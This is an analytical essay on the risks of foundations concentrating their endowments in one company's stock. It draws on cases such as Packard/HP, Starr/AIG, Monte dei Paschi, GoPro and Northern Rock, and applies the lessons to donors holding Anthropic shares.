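Before he died in 1996, David Packard, who co-founded the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP), encouraged his foundation's trustees to keep their HP stock. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003) reports that HP made up most of the portfolio and that the foundation's only other company holding was Agilent, an HP spin-off. HP's shares fell 74%, according to The Daily Record's *Foundations tend to hold tightly to equities, and lose billions in slump* (2003). The trustees didn't decide to halve both holdings until the summer of 2002, after most of the losses had occurred.

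The director of one former grantee called the concentration "just insane", while the foundation's finance chief said "We had a great run." The rise in HP's share price did help pay for $616 million of grants in 2000, but charities that had expanded with that money then had to find other funding.

In Siena, the foundation wanted to control the bank. *1995-2025 Una comunità che cresce insieme* (Brozzetti, Mazzini and Bertelli, 2025), a history published by the foundation, quotes a former president who said that owning less than 50% had been taboo for years. Local leaders wanted to keep the bank independent and its headquarters in the city. The former president said "too much love" and local pride had blinded them to the danger.

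Brozzetti and colleagues estimate that a diversified holding of eurozone bank shares would have lost about 50%, and that owning a single bank cost the foundation roughly another 35% of its assets. It therefore kept about €15 of every €100 instead of €50. The estimate is rough because it compares the foundation's accounts with market prices, but it gives a sense of how much a donor who swapped Anthropic stock for a basket of AI shares could lose in an AI slump.

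The Starr Foundation's chairman, Maurice Greenberg, had run the insurer AIG until 2005. In 2003 the foundation had $3.2 billion, all in AIG stock, according to Schiff's Insurance Observer's *AIG's Secret Connection with Director* (2003). After AIG disclosed huge losses on contracts that insured debt against default, the foundation sued. According to the magazine CFO, it claimed that AIG's leaders had "fraudulently reassured" it in 2007 and that it would otherwise have sold shares. By its own account, then, the foundation misjudged the risk even though its chairman had led AIG for decades. A former Anthropic employee could similarly overestimate how much she still knows about the company.

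The GoPro case is the most similar to an Anthropic employee's gift. In October 2014, GoPro's founder, Nicholas Woodman, and his wife Jill gave about 5.8 million shares to a new donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2014) valued the gift at $500 million. A waiver let them give before the lockup ended, and the share price fell 9.4% to $83.14 that day, according to Fox Business' *GoPro Slides as CEO Donates 5.8M Shares to Charity*.

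The community foundation still reported 5.56 million GoPro shares in March 2019, according to *Silicon Valley Community Foundation Q3 2023 significant ownership*. Some of those shares may have come from other donors, but the fund appears to have sold very little. DIYPhotography's *GoPro CEO Buys $20 Million In Stock To Keep The Company Afloat* reports that Woodman bought stock at $1.77 a share in November 2025. At that price, the original gift would have been worth about $10 million. An early, tax-free sale could have preserved most of the $500 million for charity.

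Other foundations did well by keeping their shares. The Lilly Endowment kept a large stake in the drug maker Eli Lilly and became one of the richest foundations in the United States. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation, endowed with stock in its founder's cereal company, approved $229.8 million of grants in the year to August 2003, up from $213.1 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Packard was making its deepest cuts at about the same time. The Ford Foundation and the Wellcome Trust sold their shares in their founders' companies in stages, and both are still among the world's largest foundations.

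### Why these cases give no failure rate

The table includes only funders whose company's shares fell, so it can't show how often concentrated foundations get into trouble. Reporters write about a foundation that dismisses a third of its staff, but rarely about one whose single stock performs normally for a decade. Foundations that sold early are also missing from the table because their holdings were no longer concentrated.

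Suppose 100 foundations each rely on one company and ten of them collapse. If reporters cover eight of the collapses and only five of the other 90 foundations, a reader who counts the stories will calculate a failure rate of 62%, although the true rate is 10%.

To measure the real rate, a researcher would need to list every foundation with, say, more than half its assets in one stock on a given date, then follow them for 10 or 20 years. This is possible for US private foundations, which list their investments in public tax returns, but individual DAFs don't publish such accounts. Studies of single stocks show how often prices collapse, but not whether a foundation's board sells in time or has other money to spend.

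Surveys of large foundations show typical losses for comparison. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Assets Sag* (2002) reports that assets fell by a median of 10% at 131 grantmakers in 2001. Its *Taking a Big Hit* (2009) reports a median fall of 28% at 60 grantmakers in 2008, about half the Starr Foundation's loss. These surveys cover only foundations that replied, and the medians don't separate concentrated portfolios from diversified ones.

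Even diversified foundations often cut grants. Of 73 that described their plans for 2009, 39 expected to give less, 12 to give more and 22 to give about the same. The Ralph M. Parsons Foundation in Los Angeles based its budget on a five-year average of its assets, but after losing 37% it still planned to cut its grants from $19.1 million to about $14 million. The MacArthur Foundation kept its giving at $260 million, and its president credited the reserve it had built in good years.

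### How the losses reached grantees

The Packard Foundation honoured all its multi-year grants, so the cuts fell on charities that needed a renewal or a first grant. It expected to pay out about $400 million in 2003, or 8.6% of its assets, but budgeted only $200 million for new grants, so at least half the payments would go to earlier promises. The foundation warned grantees by letter in September 2002 that it might not renew many grants, and set aside at least $20 million to ease the loss for those it was dropping.

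The foundation also protected causes its founders had cared about. A children's hospital kept a seven-year, $230 million grant, while arts funding fell from $15 million in 2001 to $3.5 million in 2003. Funding for a programme that helped charities improve their management fell from $43.8 million in 2000 to $3 million. One consultant complained that the foundation had protected "the family commitments" at the expense of more strategic work. Anthropic donors who lose money may likewise keep supporting groups they know and drop training or other work that benefits the whole field.

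Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, kept a $1 billion pledge by paying it more slowly. In 1997 he promised UN causes $100 million of Time Warner stock a year for ten years. The total was about a third of his net worth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Praises Infusion of Cash, Confidence*. After Time Warner merged with the internet company AOL, the value of his shares fell from nearly $7.5 billion to $1.6 billion within about a year. He had paid half the pledge by then, and chose to spread the other $500 million over ten years instead of five.

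Turner denied that the share price was the reason. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New Support Extends Life of United Nations Fund* (2002), he said that the stock was worth about as much as when he made the pledge, and that his foundation's board had persuaded him a longer schedule would attract other donors. But the fall in his fortune probably mattered too. A yearly payment of $100 million was about 3% of his wealth in 1997 and would have grown to 6%. Halving the payment brought that share back to about 3%. He had paid $917 million by October 2012, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2012).

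The delay reduced the money's value even though he paid most of it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the slower schedule made the remaining $500 million worth about 11% less. If there were a 10% chance each year that the money would stop being useful, as some AI safety donors might assume, the loss would be about 20%.

Groups without a long-term promise from Turner fared worse. His family foundation, which mainly funded conservation and population work, halved its giving from nearly $70 million and cut its staff from 19 to six, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Belt-Tightening at Two Foundations Puts the Squeeze on Charities* (2002). It also stopped considering new requests for a year.

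The Global Fund for Women had grants from both Turner's foundation and Packard, which relied on different companies but lost money in the same slump. The fund could cope because it had 300 institutional supporters. One of them, the Gates Foundation, had moved much of its endowment out of the stock market and doubled its support for the fund to $1 million over two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that a budget research group founded by Robert Greenstein cut several hundred thousand dollars from its 2002 budget because it expected Packard and others to give less.

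In Siena and north-east England, the troubled banks were also major employers. Local charities therefore lost grants just as job losses threatened to increase the need for their help, which is the opposite of a mission hedge.

### What kept grants going

The Novo Nordisk Foundation raised its giving in 2025, even though it lost more than a third of its assets that year. It controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, which sells Ozempic, and the Danish biotechnology firm Novonesis. Novo Holdings, which manages the foundation's wealth, reports that assets fell from DKK 1,060 billion to DKK 694 billion. The foundation's stakes in the two companies lost about 45% of their value, while its other investments grew from DKK 216 billion to DKK 226 billion.

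Like Open Philanthropy in 2022, the foundation could afford the increase because its spending was low, with grants of DKK 11.8 billion equal to only 1.1% of its assets at the start of the year. Its investments outside the Novo companies could have paid for 18 years of grants at that rate. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* states that about half of Novo Holdings' results over the past decade came from Novo company dividends and the rest from other investments. However, one bad year is a mild test, and Novo Nordisk remained very profitable.

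The Starr Foundation limited its losses by selling AIG shares before the worst of the crash. Its president said it had sold two thirds of them between 2006 and 2008. AIG's stock lost about 97% in 2008. If Starr's roughly $3 billion had all been in AIG at the start of that year, less than $100 million would have been left at the end. Starr still had about $1.3 billion. If its other assets fell 28%, like those of the median foundation, about two fifths of its money was in AIG at the start of 2008.

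The Northern Rock Foundation survived for years on its reserves and government help. Under an agreement made when Northern Rock became a bank in 1997, the foundation received 5% of the bank's annual pre-tax profits and held 15% of its shares, so both its income and its shareholding depended on the same company. Robinson (2015) found in *Northern Rock Foundation History and Achievements*, a review commissioned by the foundation, that the foundation had considered a fall in its income but thought it unlikely. In mid-2007 it planned to give £34 million that year and hoped its shares might one day provide an endowment of about £1 billion.

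That September, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, and the government took over the bank five months later. The foundation's shares became worthless and it cut about half its staff. But it had saved £32 million, enough for 14 months of grants at the 2006 rate or three years at the 2008 rate. The government also had the bank pay the foundation £15 million a year for three years. That was more than the whole reserve, and AI safety charities can't count on a similar rescue.

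The foundation looked for other corporate donors, but the companies it approached wanted to run their own giving. Virgin Money, which bought part of the bank, offered £1 million a year for five years if the foundation could raise another £3 million a year locally. Virgin Money and the foundation concluded that it couldn't, partly because it would have competed with other local funders. The foundation still had enough in reserve to close in an orderly way. From 2013 it invited only selected organisations to apply, focused on helping them survive without it, and later added to the endowments of local community foundations. It expected to close in 2016, more than eight years after the run on the bank.

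The Monte dei Paschi foundation sold most of its shares in the bank late, but it kept enough money to continue on a much smaller scale. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that it owned 33.5% of the bank before its 2014 sales. Those sales raised €685 million and left it with about 5.5%, according to stol.it. The foundation then spread its money across shares, bonds and other assets, and received about €200 million from legal settlements in 2020 and 2021. In 2024 it awarded €11.6 million, about a tenth of its yearly average in the decade to 2014.
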